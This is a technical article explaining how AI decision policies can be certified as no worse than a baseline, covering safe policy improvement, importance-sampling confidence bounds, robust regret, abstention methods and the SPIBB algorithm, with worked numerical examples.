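# Certifying AI actions as improvements over a baseline policy

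## What a guarantee relative to a baseline says

A relative guarantee is a proof that an automated decision system does no worse than a baseline, the existing default. The baseline might be the controller now running a turbine, the treatment rule a hospital already follows, or in some cases no intervention at all. This is a more modest guarantee than a proof that the system behaves about as well as any system could. Baselines appear in three largely separate lines of AI research. Safe policy improvement uses logged data to compute a new decision rule that is, with high probability, no worse than the old one. Backup controllers and shields let a trusted component take over before a system gets into danger. Research on side effects uses impact measures, which penalise an agent for moving the world away from a default course of events.

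### Policies, returns and the Markov decision process

The mathematics usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a decision-maker who acts repeatedly in a changing situation. An MDP consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number that scores each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action.

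Following a policy from a starting state produces a run of states, actions and rewards. The return of the run is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses γ = 0.95 in its experiments. With that value, a reward 14 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one, and if no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

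Runs differ by chance even under one fixed policy, so the theory compares policies by their expected return. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, call the expected return of a policy π its performance, ρ(π). Each policy has one true performance, but in safe policy improvement the analyst can't calculate it because the transition probabilities are unknown. The analyst has only a log of what happened under some behaviour policy.

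### The two guarantees, symbol by symbol

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, define what it takes for an algorithm to find a near-optimal policy from data. In the notation used here, the policy π that it returns must satisfy

Pr(ρ(π) > ρ(π*) − ε) > 1 − δ,

where π* is the best policy there is and ε is the shortfall that the definition tolerates. The relative guarantee has the same shape with a different point of comparison:

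Pr(ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here π is the candidate policy awaiting approval, and π_b is the baseline policy. Both scores are expected returns in the true environment, not in a model fitted to the log. The slack ζ is the largest shortfall below the baseline that the guarantee permits, and the failure probability δ is the largest permitted chance that the guarantee is false.

Slack is measured in units of return, so a value of ζ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the returns. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns can run from −20 to 20. ζ = 1 is small relative to that range, but it is half the return of a baseline that earns 2. With any positive slack, a policy slightly worse than the baseline can also count as an "improvement". *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points this out when it introduces ζ, and *Data-Efficient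 Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls the quantity an admissible performance loss. An older paper, *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016), uses ζ with the opposite sign, as the margin by which the new policy beats the baseline, and its definition of a "safe" policy allows no shortfall.

The meaning of δ depends on what counts as random. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues treat only the data set as random, so a given policy either meets the requirement or does not. On this frequentist reading, with δ = 0.05, if someone collected many complete data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the resulting policies should break the requirement. Laroche and colleagues instead hold the log fixed and treat the environment as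 uncertain. On their Bayesian reading, there is at most a 5% probability, given this log, that the environment is one where the candidate falls short. The Bayesian guarantee applies to the specific candidate rather than to the algorithm's failure rate across data sets, but it requires a prior over environments.

Because ρ is an average, a candidate can satisfy the guarantee with certainty and still produce individual runs far worse than any the baseline produced. So δ is not the chance that a particular run goes badly, on either reading.

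### Why improvement is easier to establish than optimality

The best policy scores at least as high as the baseline, so a policy that scores at most ε below the best also scores at most ε below the baseline. An optimality guarantee therefore implies a guarantee relative to the baseline with the same ε. A relative guarantee does not imply an optimality guarantee, and it can require far less data.

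A claim that a policy is optimal compares it with all possible policies, including those built from actions that nobody has tried. Xiao and colleagues studied how much data such a claim requires when a fixed policy, chosen in advance, collects all the data. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows like A^min(S−1, H)/ε², where A is the number of actions, S the number of states and H the length of a run. With two actions, runs of 20 steps and more than 20 states, the numerator is already about a million. Intuitively, a large reward may depend on one particular sequence of actions, which a policy fixed in advance will hardly ever take. Xiao and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed remains exponential even when the analyst starts with an almost optimal policy.

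A relative claim needs evidence only about what the candidate policy changes. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) shows this in a simple setting with several types of patient and one treatment to give or withhold. The baselines are to treat everyone and to treat no one. To output the optimal policy, the paper's algorithm must be confident about the sign of the treatment effect for every type. To output an improving policy, it needs only one type that the treatment clearly helps and one that the treatment clearly harms. It can abstain on the rest, which get whatever the baseline prescribes. Suppose there are ten types, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, two types have effects of +1 and −1, and the other eight have effects of 0.1. With δ = 0.05, the paper's bounds require about 48 observations of each type under each option to find an improving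 policy, and about 4,800 to find the optimal one. If the effect on some type is exactly zero, no amount of data is enough to determine the optimal policy, even though the choice for that type makes no difference.

A guarantee relative to a baseline can also be easier to establish because much of the uncertainty about the environment affects both policies alike. Suppose two environments are compatible with the log. The baseline would earn 50 in one and 70 in the other, while the candidate would earn 53 and 73. A common test compares the candidate's worst case, 53, with the baseline's best case, 70, and rejects the candidate even though it is better by 3 in both environments. Petrik and colleagues point out that even the baseline may fail this test when compared with itself. They instead compare the two policies within each possible environment and look for the policy whose smallest advantage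 over the baseline is largest.

This reduces the data needed but not the computation. Petrik and colleagues prove that the exact comparison is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, though the comparison becomes tractable when the consequences of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. Guaranteeing improvement is easier than guaranteeing optimality, but it can still be hard. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) checked the proved bounds on two benchmarks and found that they became useful only with huge amounts of data.

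### The unchanged baseline always passes

An algorithm that ignores the data and returns the baseline satisfies the relative guarantee for every ζ ≥ 0 and every δ. Petrik and colleagues note that the baseline's advantage over itself is zero in every possible environment, so their problem always has a safe solution. Thomas and colleagues let their algorithms return "No Solution Found" when there is too little evidence, and the user can then keep the existing policy. They also note that an algorithm that always returns this result trivially meets every safety requirement.

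A low failure rate carries little information unless we also know how often the algorithm changed the policy, because an algorithm that always returns the baseline never fails. The improvement that an algorithm gives up to keep its guarantee is its conservatism, which has to be measured separately. Thomas and colleagues report both how often their algorithm failed and how often it changed the policy in a study of insulin dosing, run on a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The policy sets the dose that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal, and a new policy must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than it was under the initial policy. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that broke this requirement. A separate plot of the probability that it returned a policy different from the initial one shows that it was able to improve on the initial policy with between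 one and five months of data.

### Four roles for a baseline

A baseline can have several roles, each with different requirements. In the insulin study, the initial policy is the standard for judging the new policy, the source of the data, and the policy the patient returns to when the algorithm finds no solution. Laroche and colleagues use their baseline in the same three ways, and their method copies the baseline's choices wherever data are scarce. In work on side effects, a baseline has a fourth role, which is to represent what would have happened otherwise.

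Comparing a policy with a baseline requires only the baseline's performance score. Laroche and colleagues observe that some methods assume the analyst knows this score and never need the baseline policy itself. If the score is low, the guarantee is easy to meet and worth little.

A baseline policy provides more useful data when its actions vary. A hospital that gives every patient 10 mg learns a lot about that dose but nothing about 12 mg. The fixed rule can still be an excellent fallback, because staff know it and its results are predictable. Adding some randomness to the doses would produce better data, but it might also make the policy worse and so lower the standard that a new policy has to beat. Xiao and colleagues describe a version of this problem in research benchmarks. The promising results nearly always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, and they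 cite a criticism that the benchmarks fail to compare the learned policy with the noise-free version. An algorithm can outperform the noisy policy merely by removing the noise.

A machine or a person must be able to carry out a fallback from whatever state the system is in when the fallback is needed. A description of what would have happened otherwise doesn't have to meet this requirement, because nobody will carry it out. Research on side effects mostly uses inaction as the baseline for what would have happened otherwise, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that such baselines are not always safe policies. For a car at speed, "the driver does nothing" is a clear baseline but a terrible fallback. Emergency braking is a far better fallback, but it does not describe how the journey would have gone without the automated driver.

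### Bounds, constraints and penalties

Methods that use a baseline also produce different kinds of result. Safe policy improvement yields the inequality above, which bounds relative return. The bound applies to an average and does not restrict which states the system passes through.

A backup controller or shield guarantees that, under certain assumptions, the system never enters a forbidden state, or does so only with a stated small probability. The proof uses the baseline to maintain this safety constraint but doesn't compare the system's return with the baseline's. A robot whose shield keeps it parked all day therefore satisfies the constraint but receives no reward.

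An agent penalised with an impact measure maximises V − μP, where V is the value of its task, P is the measured departure from the default course of events and μ is the weight on the penalty. The penalty certifies nothing unless someone also proves a bound on what an agent trained with it will do. *Low impact agency* (2023) explains that if μ is too high the agent does nothing, and if it is too low the agent may still cause a large unintended impact. The paper concludes that even with a correct penalty function, turning the penalty into a satisfactory constraint remains an open problem. The same weakness appears outside the impact literature. In the insulin study, Thomas and colleagues compared their algorithm with a standard one whose reward already penalised low blood sugar, and the standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common.

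### An invented dosing example

The figures in this example are made up. A hospital's dosing rule cures 70% of patients and seriously harms 1%. A candidate rule cures 74% and seriously harms 3%. Each patient gets one dose, and the return is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, so ρ is the cure rate.

Suppose a trial applies each rule to the same number of patients and reproduces these rates exactly. By the usual normal approximation, about 680 patients per rule are enough to certify, with δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0, that the candidate cures at least as many patients as the baseline. Allowing a slack of two percentage points reduces this to about 300. The certificate is correct, but the hospital relying on it would adopt a rule that, for every 1,000 patients, cures 40 more and seriously harms 20 more. With 680 patients per rule, the trial would record about 20 serious harms under the candidate and 7 under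 the baseline, but these don't affect the test because the return doesn't include harm.

One remedy is to include harm in the return. If each serious harm cancels w cures, the baseline scores 0.70 − 0.01w and the candidate 0.74 − 0.03w. The two are equal at w = 2. Anyone who thinks a serious harm is worse than losing two cures should consider the candidate worse than the baseline, and it could not be certified as an improvement in that return. But somebody must choose w, and that choice determines whether the candidate counts as an improvement.

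Thomas and colleagues prefer a separate requirement on harm, because earlier methods with a guaranteed improvement count only a fall in the main objective as bad behaviour, which makes them unsuitable where a policy can improve that objective and still do more harm. In their framework the hospital would add a second condition, with its own failure probability, that the candidate must not harm more patients than the old rule does. If each condition may fail with probability 0.05, both hold together with probability at least 0.90. The candidate fails the condition on harm, so the hospital keeps its old rule and forgoes four percentage points of cures. The condition still permits as much harm as the old rule causes, so a later candidate that also seriously harmed 1% of patients would pass.

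## Testing a candidate policy on logged data

The hospital in the dosing example could try both rules on patients before choosing between them. Often, though, nobody will run an unproven policy even in a trial, and the only evidence is a log of what happened under the current policy. The analyst must then estimate from that log how a candidate would have done, and allow for the error in the estimate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built an algorithm around a statistical test that does this. The user chooses a failure probability δ and a performance level ρ₋, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy scoring below ρ₋ is at most δ.

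In their experiments they set ρ₋ to an estimate of the baseline policy's performance, which gives a guarantee relative to the baseline with no allowance for a drop in performance. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, because the test compares the candidate with the estimate rather than with the baseline's true performance. If the estimate is too low, a candidate slightly worse than the baseline can pass without the test making an error.

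### One search, one test

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Put one fifth of the logged runs in a search set and four fifths in a test set.
2. Use the search set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Reweight the returns in the test set so that they estimate the candidate's performance.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on that performance.
5. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

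The test needs fresh data, and the algorithm can run it only once. Suppose the algorithm tested two candidates on the same data and returned whichever passed. If both are worse than the baseline, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck (with δ = 0.05), so the chance of returning a bad policy can be as high as 2δ, or 10%. When each candidate's chance is exactly 5%, the error rate is 10% if the two never both pass and 9.75% if their results are independent. With 20 independent tests, it would be 64%.

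Searching through thousands of policies makes this much worse, because the search picks one that happens to look better in the data than it is. Thomas (2015), in his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compares searching and testing on the same log to forming a hypothesis from an experiment and then confirming it with the same results. In preliminary experiments, he found that doing so produced error rates well above the permitted level. Repeating the whole procedure also raises the risk, to at most kδ over k rounds, according to the corrected figure in Thomas (2017), *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*.

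Because only one test is available, the search should favour policies likely to pass it. For each policy, the algorithm uses the search set to predict the lower bound that a data set the size of the test set would give. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the best predicted performance. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

When there are few runs, this search overfits: it finds a policy that looks superb on the search set and then fails the test. One remedy is to consider only mixtures of a new policy π with the initial policy π₀,

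μ(a|s) = α π(a|s) + (1 − α) π₀(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm sets α by cross-validation, which means optimising on part of the search set and checking the result on the rest, several times over. A small α prevents overfitting but also rules out large improvements.

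### Reweighting the log

The third step uses importance sampling. Take a logged run with return R, in which the behaviour policy π_b took actions a₁, a₂, … in states s₁, s₂, …. Its reweighted return is

X = R × π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π_b(a₂|s₂) × …,

with one ratio for each step. Runs that the candidate would have produced more often than the behaviour policy did get a weight above 1, and runs that it would have produced less often get a weight below 1.

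Suppose that, in a one-step case, the old policy gives treatment A to 80% of patients and B to 20%. A cures 50% of those who get it and B cures 70%, so the old policy cures 54% overall. The candidate would give A to 40% and B to 60%. Each logged patient on A therefore gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each on B gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The average reweighted result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.7 = 0.62, which is the candidate's cure rate.

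This calculation requires no model of how states follow one another, and it remains correct when the policy sees only part of the state. It requires the probability with which the behaviour policy took each logged action, and it assumes that the environment stays as it was when the log was made. If the candidate would take an action that the behaviour policy never takes, the log contains no runs with that action. Thomas and his co-authors scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the missing runs count as returns of 0. The estimate is then too low, but a lower bound based on it still holds.

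### Three ways to compute the bound

The average of the reweighted returns is right in expectation, but it may be too high for any particular log. Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to allow for this.

The first is a concentration inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution of the reweighted returns. It replaces every value above a cap c with c. This can only lower the true mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a lower bound on the original mean. With n runs, capped values of average Y and standard deviation s, the bound is

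Y − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

A high cap makes the second term large, while a low cap discards much of the return. The algorithm chooses the cap c using a twentieth of the values and computes the bound from the rest.

The second is Student's t-test, which subtracts only t × s/√n from the uncapped average. For large n and δ = 0.05, t is about 1.64, while the matching factor in the concentration inequality is about 2.72. The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is roughly true only for large samples. The third method, the bootstrap, is also approximate. It draws 2,000 new samples from the observed values, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to set the bound, with corrections for bias and skew. The paper calls the algorithm "safe" when it uses the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" when it uses either of the others, because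 those methods can exceed the permitted error rate.

"High Confidence Policy Improvement" tests how often each bound fails, using samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a skewed distribution with a known mean of 100. A 95% lower bound counted as an error whenever it exceeded 100. In 100,000 trials, the concentration inequality produced no errors. The t-test's error rate was below the permitted 5% in small samples and approached 5% as samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5% throughout. When Thomas reran the simulation with a million trials for his dissertation, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

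The t-test is conservative here because the distribution has a long upper tail. A small sample usually misses the rare large values, so its average is too low. If the sample includes one, the average rises, but so does the standard deviation, which keeps the bound low.

The simulation probably understates how extreme real reweighted returns can be. In 100,000 draws from its distribution, the largest value would typically be about seven times the mean. In a driving task examined in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the largest of 100,000 reweighted returns was about 316 and the mean was 0.191, a ratio of more than 1,600. An approximate method that stays close to 5% in the simulation might not do so in the driving task.

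### A grid, a car and an advertising simulator

Thomas and his co-authors tested their algorithm on three tasks with δ = 0.05. In the first, an agent has at most ten steps to cross a 4 × 4 grid and loses a point at each step. The initial policy was hand-made and decent but left room for improvement, with an average return of 0.22 on the scale from 0 to 1. In Thomas's dissertation, which uses a refined form of the weights, only the bootstrap combined with the mixing remedy changed the policy with 50 logged runs, while every version improved it with 700.

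The second task is mountain car, a standard problem in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth to gain speed. With 50 runs, the concentration inequality never led to a change of policy in 100 trials. With 900 runs it produced improvements, and mixing with the initial policy lowered the number of runs needed to 400. The t-test and the bootstrap required less data, reaching an average return of about 0.6 with 200 runs. With 5,000 runs all three methods moved straight to an optimal policy, so in this task the strict guarantee required more data but led to an equally good final policy.

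The third task is to choose advertisements for visitors to a company's website. The policies ran on a simulator fitted to real data, not on live visitors. In the version described in the paper on off-policy evaluation, the simulator represents a visitor by 31 numbers, and the policy chooses between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times, with a reward of 1 for each click. A policy that chose at random got a click on only about 0.38% of steps, so most logged runs had no clicks.

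In an example from the dissertation, the existing policy had an observed click rate of 0.00432. From 100,000 logged runs, Thomas computed a 95% lower bound of 0.00447 for a new policy, which was enough to pass. The new policy's actual rate in the simulator was 0.004957, nearly 15% better than the old one, but the test could certify an advantage of only about 3.5%.

Experiments that applied the algorithm repeatedly also measured how often a policy that passed was in fact too poor. There were no such errors on the grid or in advertising, and the rate in mountain car was below 0.6%. The advertising result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten trials. If each trial had a 5% chance of an error, ten trials would be free of errors about 60% of the time. The grid and mountain car experiments had 100 trials each, and their error rates were clearly below the permitted 5%.

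An error rate so far below its limit also means that the algorithm rejects many good candidates. Laroche and colleagues later included it in a benchmark on a 5 × 5 grid and tried several settings of δ, of which 0.9 performed best. That setting permits a 90% probability of failure, which is hardly a guarantee, so a user who wants δ = 0.05 should expect less improvement than the benchmark shows for the method.

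### Why long runs defeat reweighting

The ratios multiply, so weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the candidate always takes the first. The ratio at each step is 1/0.5 = 2 if the log shows the first action and 0 if it shows the second. After 20 steps, a run with only the first action has a weight of 2²⁰, about one million, and every other run has a weight of zero.

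Only about one logged run in a million will be of the useful kind. A log of 100,000 runs has a 91% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate of the candidate's performance is zero. If the log contains one, the estimate is about ten times that run's return, which may be far above the largest possible return. The estimates are correct on average over many logs, but an estimate from a single log is unreliable.

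Logged data remain useful over longer runs when the candidate is closer to the behaviour policy, but they still become less informative as runs lengthen. If the candidate takes the first action with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged runs by the average squared weight to estimate how many runs of the candidate itself would be equally informative. By this rule, 100,000 logged runs are as informative as about 46,000 runs of the candidate when each run has 20 steps, but only about 39 when each has 200, even though the policy's change at each step is the same.

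In a version of mountain car with only 20 steps, such weights made the largest possible reweighted return exceed one billion, which takes a ratio of just under 3 at each step. Thomas and colleagues computed four 95% lower bounds from the same 100,000 runs, whose average was 0.191. Two standard inequalities that depend on the largest possible value gave −5,831,000 and −129,703, which are useless because the quantity cannot be negative. Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed value instead, gave 0.055. The capped inequality gave 0.154, with the best cap at around 100. Capping therefore made the test usable at 20 steps, but it can't supply information that the log lacks. If nearly all of the candidate's expected return lies in runs missing from the log, every valid lower bound will be close to zero.

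Guo (2017) notes in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the amount of data importance sampling requires can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. He proposes policies that choose "options", actions that each last for several steps, so that a run contains fewer choices and the weight contains fewer ratios. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give an estimator whose mean squared error is often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods. Both are real improvements, but a better estimate doesn't guarantee that the candidate policy improves on the baseline, and Thomas lists long runs and large differences between the two policies as cases that are still infeasible.

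### Comparing two policies in one model

A different approach is to fit a model to the log and keep track of how wrong it may be. Petrik and colleagues estimate the probability of each next state after each action. They then consider every environment whose probabilities lie within a stated distance of these estimates. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states, so it can never exceed 2. If the log contains N observations of an action in a state, one valid choice of distance is

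e = √((2/N) ln(SA·2^S/δ)),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, 100 observations give a distance of about 0.7, and it takes about 5,000 to bring it down to 0.1. With 12 observations or fewer, the formula excludes nothing.

In this notation, the usual test of worst case against best case passes a candidate π if

min over ξ of ρ(π, ξ) ≥ max over ξ of ρ(π_b, ξ),

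where ξ ranges over the possible environments and may differ between the two sides. Petrik and his co-authors instead choose the policy that maximises

min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ)],

where both returns come from the same environment.

The usual test can reject a policy that is certain to beat the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, both policies pass through the same uncertain state, so the baseline earns 10 or −10 and the optimal policy earns 11 or −9, respectively. The test keeps the baseline and forgoes a certain gain of 1. A wider range of outcomes in that state would make the test harder to pass without changing the gain, so no fixed tolerance would fix the test in general.

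The new criterion has a less expected consequence, which is that the best policy may have to randomise. In an ordinary MDP some deterministic policy is always optimal. In Example 4 of the paper there are two possible environments, and the policy has to choose between actions a₁ and a₂ in the first state. The baseline chooses a₁ and then makes a poor choice later on, which any sensible candidate corrects. The expected returns are:

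| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Smallest gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate that takes a₁ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate that takes a₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Candidate that takes each with probability 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Taking a₁ gains 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second, and taking a₂ does the reverse. If the candidate takes a₁ with probability p, its gains are p and 1 − p, and the smaller gain is largest at p = 1/2. So no deterministic policy guarantees any gain, but the even mixture guarantees 1/2 in either environment. The usual test would reject this mixture because its worst case of 1.5 is below the baseline's best case of 2. The guaranteed gain is an expected value, though, and in either environment half of the runs will use the action that gains nothing there.

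### The cost of an exact comparison

The NP-hardness result of Petrik and his co-authors holds even when the candidate is fixed and the only task is to find the environment in which it compares worst with the baseline. The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve Boolean satisfiability, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. For a single policy, an algorithm can find the worst environment by working backwards state by state and choosing the most harmful transition probabilities in each. This method fails for the difference between two policies because probabilities that lower the candidate's return in some state may also lower the baseline's, and the effect of each drop depends on how often that policy reaches the state.

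Their practical algorithm assumes zero error for every action the baseline takes. The baseline then has the same return in every environment, so only the candidate's worst case matters, and a standard method finds the best policy in polynomial time. They make this assumption because the baseline often produced the log, so there may be plenty of data on its actions, and because errors that affect both policies alike largely cancel.

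In a simulated problem about customers of an online system, averaged over 40 runs, this algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples. A policy optimized in the fitted model, with no allowance for error, could be much worse than the baseline. The data came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, so the first reason for the assumption did not apply, but the algorithm still did well. In a second problem, trading energy with a battery, the physics of the battery were known and only price movements were uncertain. The algorithm was the best in most cases, though the results were averaged over only five runs.

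Laroche and colleagues left the algorithm out of their benchmarks for three reasons. First, the assumption of zero error is very restrictive. If the baseline takes every action with some probability, the algorithm treats every transition as known and reduces to ordinary optimisation in the fitted model. Second, the algorithm takes too much computation to run as many times as a proper measurement of safety requires. Third, the user has to add a conservative test to recover a guarantee, and this test failed every time in their experiments.

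The first objection is the most serious. Petrik and his co-authors define their problem for a deterministic baseline, a case where the assumption at least leaves some uncertainty in the model. But if a deterministic baseline also produced the whole log, the log contains nothing about any other action, so the assumption is most accurate when there is least evidence for a change. The battery problem avoids this because the trader's actions don't affect prices, so a log from any policy is informative about all of them.

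### Giving the uncertain cases to the baseline

The 2015 algorithm accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole, so a policy that clearly helps some patients may fail because it makes doubtful changes for others. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removes the doubtful changes before the test. The paper covers single decisions, where each person either gets a treatment or does not, and the log records the person's characteristics, the treatment and the outcome.

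The method first learns a policy that has a third option, to abstain. During learning, abstaining earns the average of the two possible outcomes plus a small bonus p. The better option beats this average by half the treatment effect, so with a bonus of 0.1, abstaining is better whenever the effect is smaller than 0.2. The algorithm finds the policy with the best estimated results on half of the training data and collects all the policies that score nearly as well. It turns each of these into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one, then uses the other half of the data to choose among them. This doesn't require estimating the effect for each person, because when many policies fit the data about equally well, they disagree on the cases that the data leave undecided.

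The next step uses the baseline's decision for every abstention. A test on separate data then computes a lower confidence bound on the difference between the new policy and the baseline, and the new policy passes if the bound is above zero. A logged case on which the two policies agree contributes exactly zero to the estimated difference, so if the new policy changes the decision for one person in ten, the other nine add no noise. This is the main advantage over a test against a fixed number, in which every case adds noise.

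The algorithm repeats this for a series of bonuses, starting with the smallest, and returns the first policy that passes. Larger bonuses keep the candidate closer to the baseline. To account for running up to k tests, the algorithm runs each one at δ/k. With k = 5 and δ = 0.05, each test runs at the 1% level, where a policy with the same estimated gain needs about twice as many cases to pass than at the 5% level. Thomas's dissertation had listed dividing δ this way as a possible alternative to a single test, but did not settle which was better.

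Sawarni and colleagues compared their method with two versions of the 2015 algorithm, one with the t-test and one with the capped inequality. They also compared it with a method that picked the policy with the best estimated results and tested it against the baseline. The data were synthetic, with five characteristics per person and between 200 and 5,000 people. They varied the noise in the outcomes in one set of experiments and how far the baseline was from optimal in another.

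Across more than 2,000 repetitions, the new method returned a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of cases, as δ = 0.05 requires. With 500 people or fewer, the simple third method did better than the others. With 1,000 people or more, the abstention method most often returned a policy strictly better than the baseline, and its accepted policies gained the most on average. As the noise increased, it still returned better policies more often than the 2015 versions, with a competitive rate of mistakes.

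The comparison covers only some of the problems the 2015 algorithm was designed for. Each simulated person gets one decision, and past treatment probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so no weight can exceed 10. The experiments therefore don't test runs of 20 or 200 steps. The test also relies on a normal approximation, so it is only semi-safe by the 2015 paper's standards. The proofs about abstention don't remove this limitation, because they count the bonus as part of the reward. Once the baseline takes over the undecided cases, there is no bonus, and any protection for the user comes from the test.

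### When the log leaves out a reason

All the reweighting methods so far assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. For example, a doctor may give a drug mainly to patients who look strong, without recording how strong they look. Those patients will then do well partly because they were already strong. Reweighting by the recorded probabilities doesn't correct for this, and a larger log only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

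Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, assume a limit on how strong such a hidden influence can be. The user chooses a number Λ, and the true odds that a person got the treatment may differ from the odds implied by the log by at most a factor of Λ. Λ = 1 means the log is complete. If the log implies a probability of 1/2 and Λ = 2, a person's true probability may lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. One of their two criteria is the smallest improvement over a reference policy across all situations that fit the log and this limit. This applies the idea of Petrik and his co-authors to a different kind of uncertainty. They note that an earlier method bounded the improvement too loosely and so gave overly conservative policies.

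The guarantee depends on Λ, which can't be determined from the log. Jin and co-authors suggest leaving out each recorded characteristic in turn, measuring how much the estimated odds change, and assuming the hidden factor is about as influential. In data from a US job-training programme, a method that ignored hidden factors recommended training for nearly everyone. As Λ increased, the robust method became more selective and favoured people with more education but low previous earnings. In data from Head Start, a US programme for young children, the method that ignored hidden factors enrolled nobody, while the robust one gave priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less education.

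## Keeping the baseline's choices where data are scarce

Using the baseline in undecided cases can also work when a policy makes many decisions in a row. The log may contain thousands of observations of some actions and only one or two of others. Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), an algorithm by Laroche and colleagues, copies the baseline wherever the log contains too few observations and optimises the policy everywhere else. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the statistical bootstrap.

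### One state worked by hand

SPIBB works with pairs, each consisting of a state and an action available there. It has five steps:

1. Count how often each pair occurs in the log.
2. Fit a model of the environment, using the observed frequency of each next state as its probability and the average observed reward as the reward.
3. Call a pair rare if its count is below a threshold N, which the user chooses.
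4. In each state, give every rare action the same probability as the baseline does. Give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value, meaning the return that the model predicts after that action.
5. Recompute the estimated values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a state that has four actions. The counts in the table are invented, but they are typical of 80 visits to the state under this baseline. The threshold is N = 20.

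| Action | Count | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Actions 1 and 4 are rare in the data, so they keep their baseline probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The remaining 0.7 goes to action 3, the better of the two well-sampled actions. The estimated value of the state rises from 2.6 to 3.0. Ordinary optimisation would always take action 4 and expect a value of 4, based on 16 observations. SPIBB can't take action 4 more often than the baseline does, and it can't drop action 1, even though it looks the worst.

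If every action in a state is rare in the log, SPIBB's new policy is identical to the baseline there. If a deterministic baseline produced the whole log, SPIBB cannot improve on it in any state, because the log contains no other actions.

### What the theorem guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy π falls short of the baseline π_b by no more than

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2SA·2^S/δ)) − [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)],

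where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, V_max the largest possible absolute return and M̂ the fitted model. This is the formula as Wienhöft and colleagues give it. The main text of the 2019 paper prints the logarithm outside the root, but the proof in its appendix has it inside.

The square root bounds the model's error for any well-sampled state-action pair, using the same distance as Petrik and his co-authors. The factor SA makes the bound hold for all pairs at once, and the factor 2^S accounts for every set of states an action might lead to.

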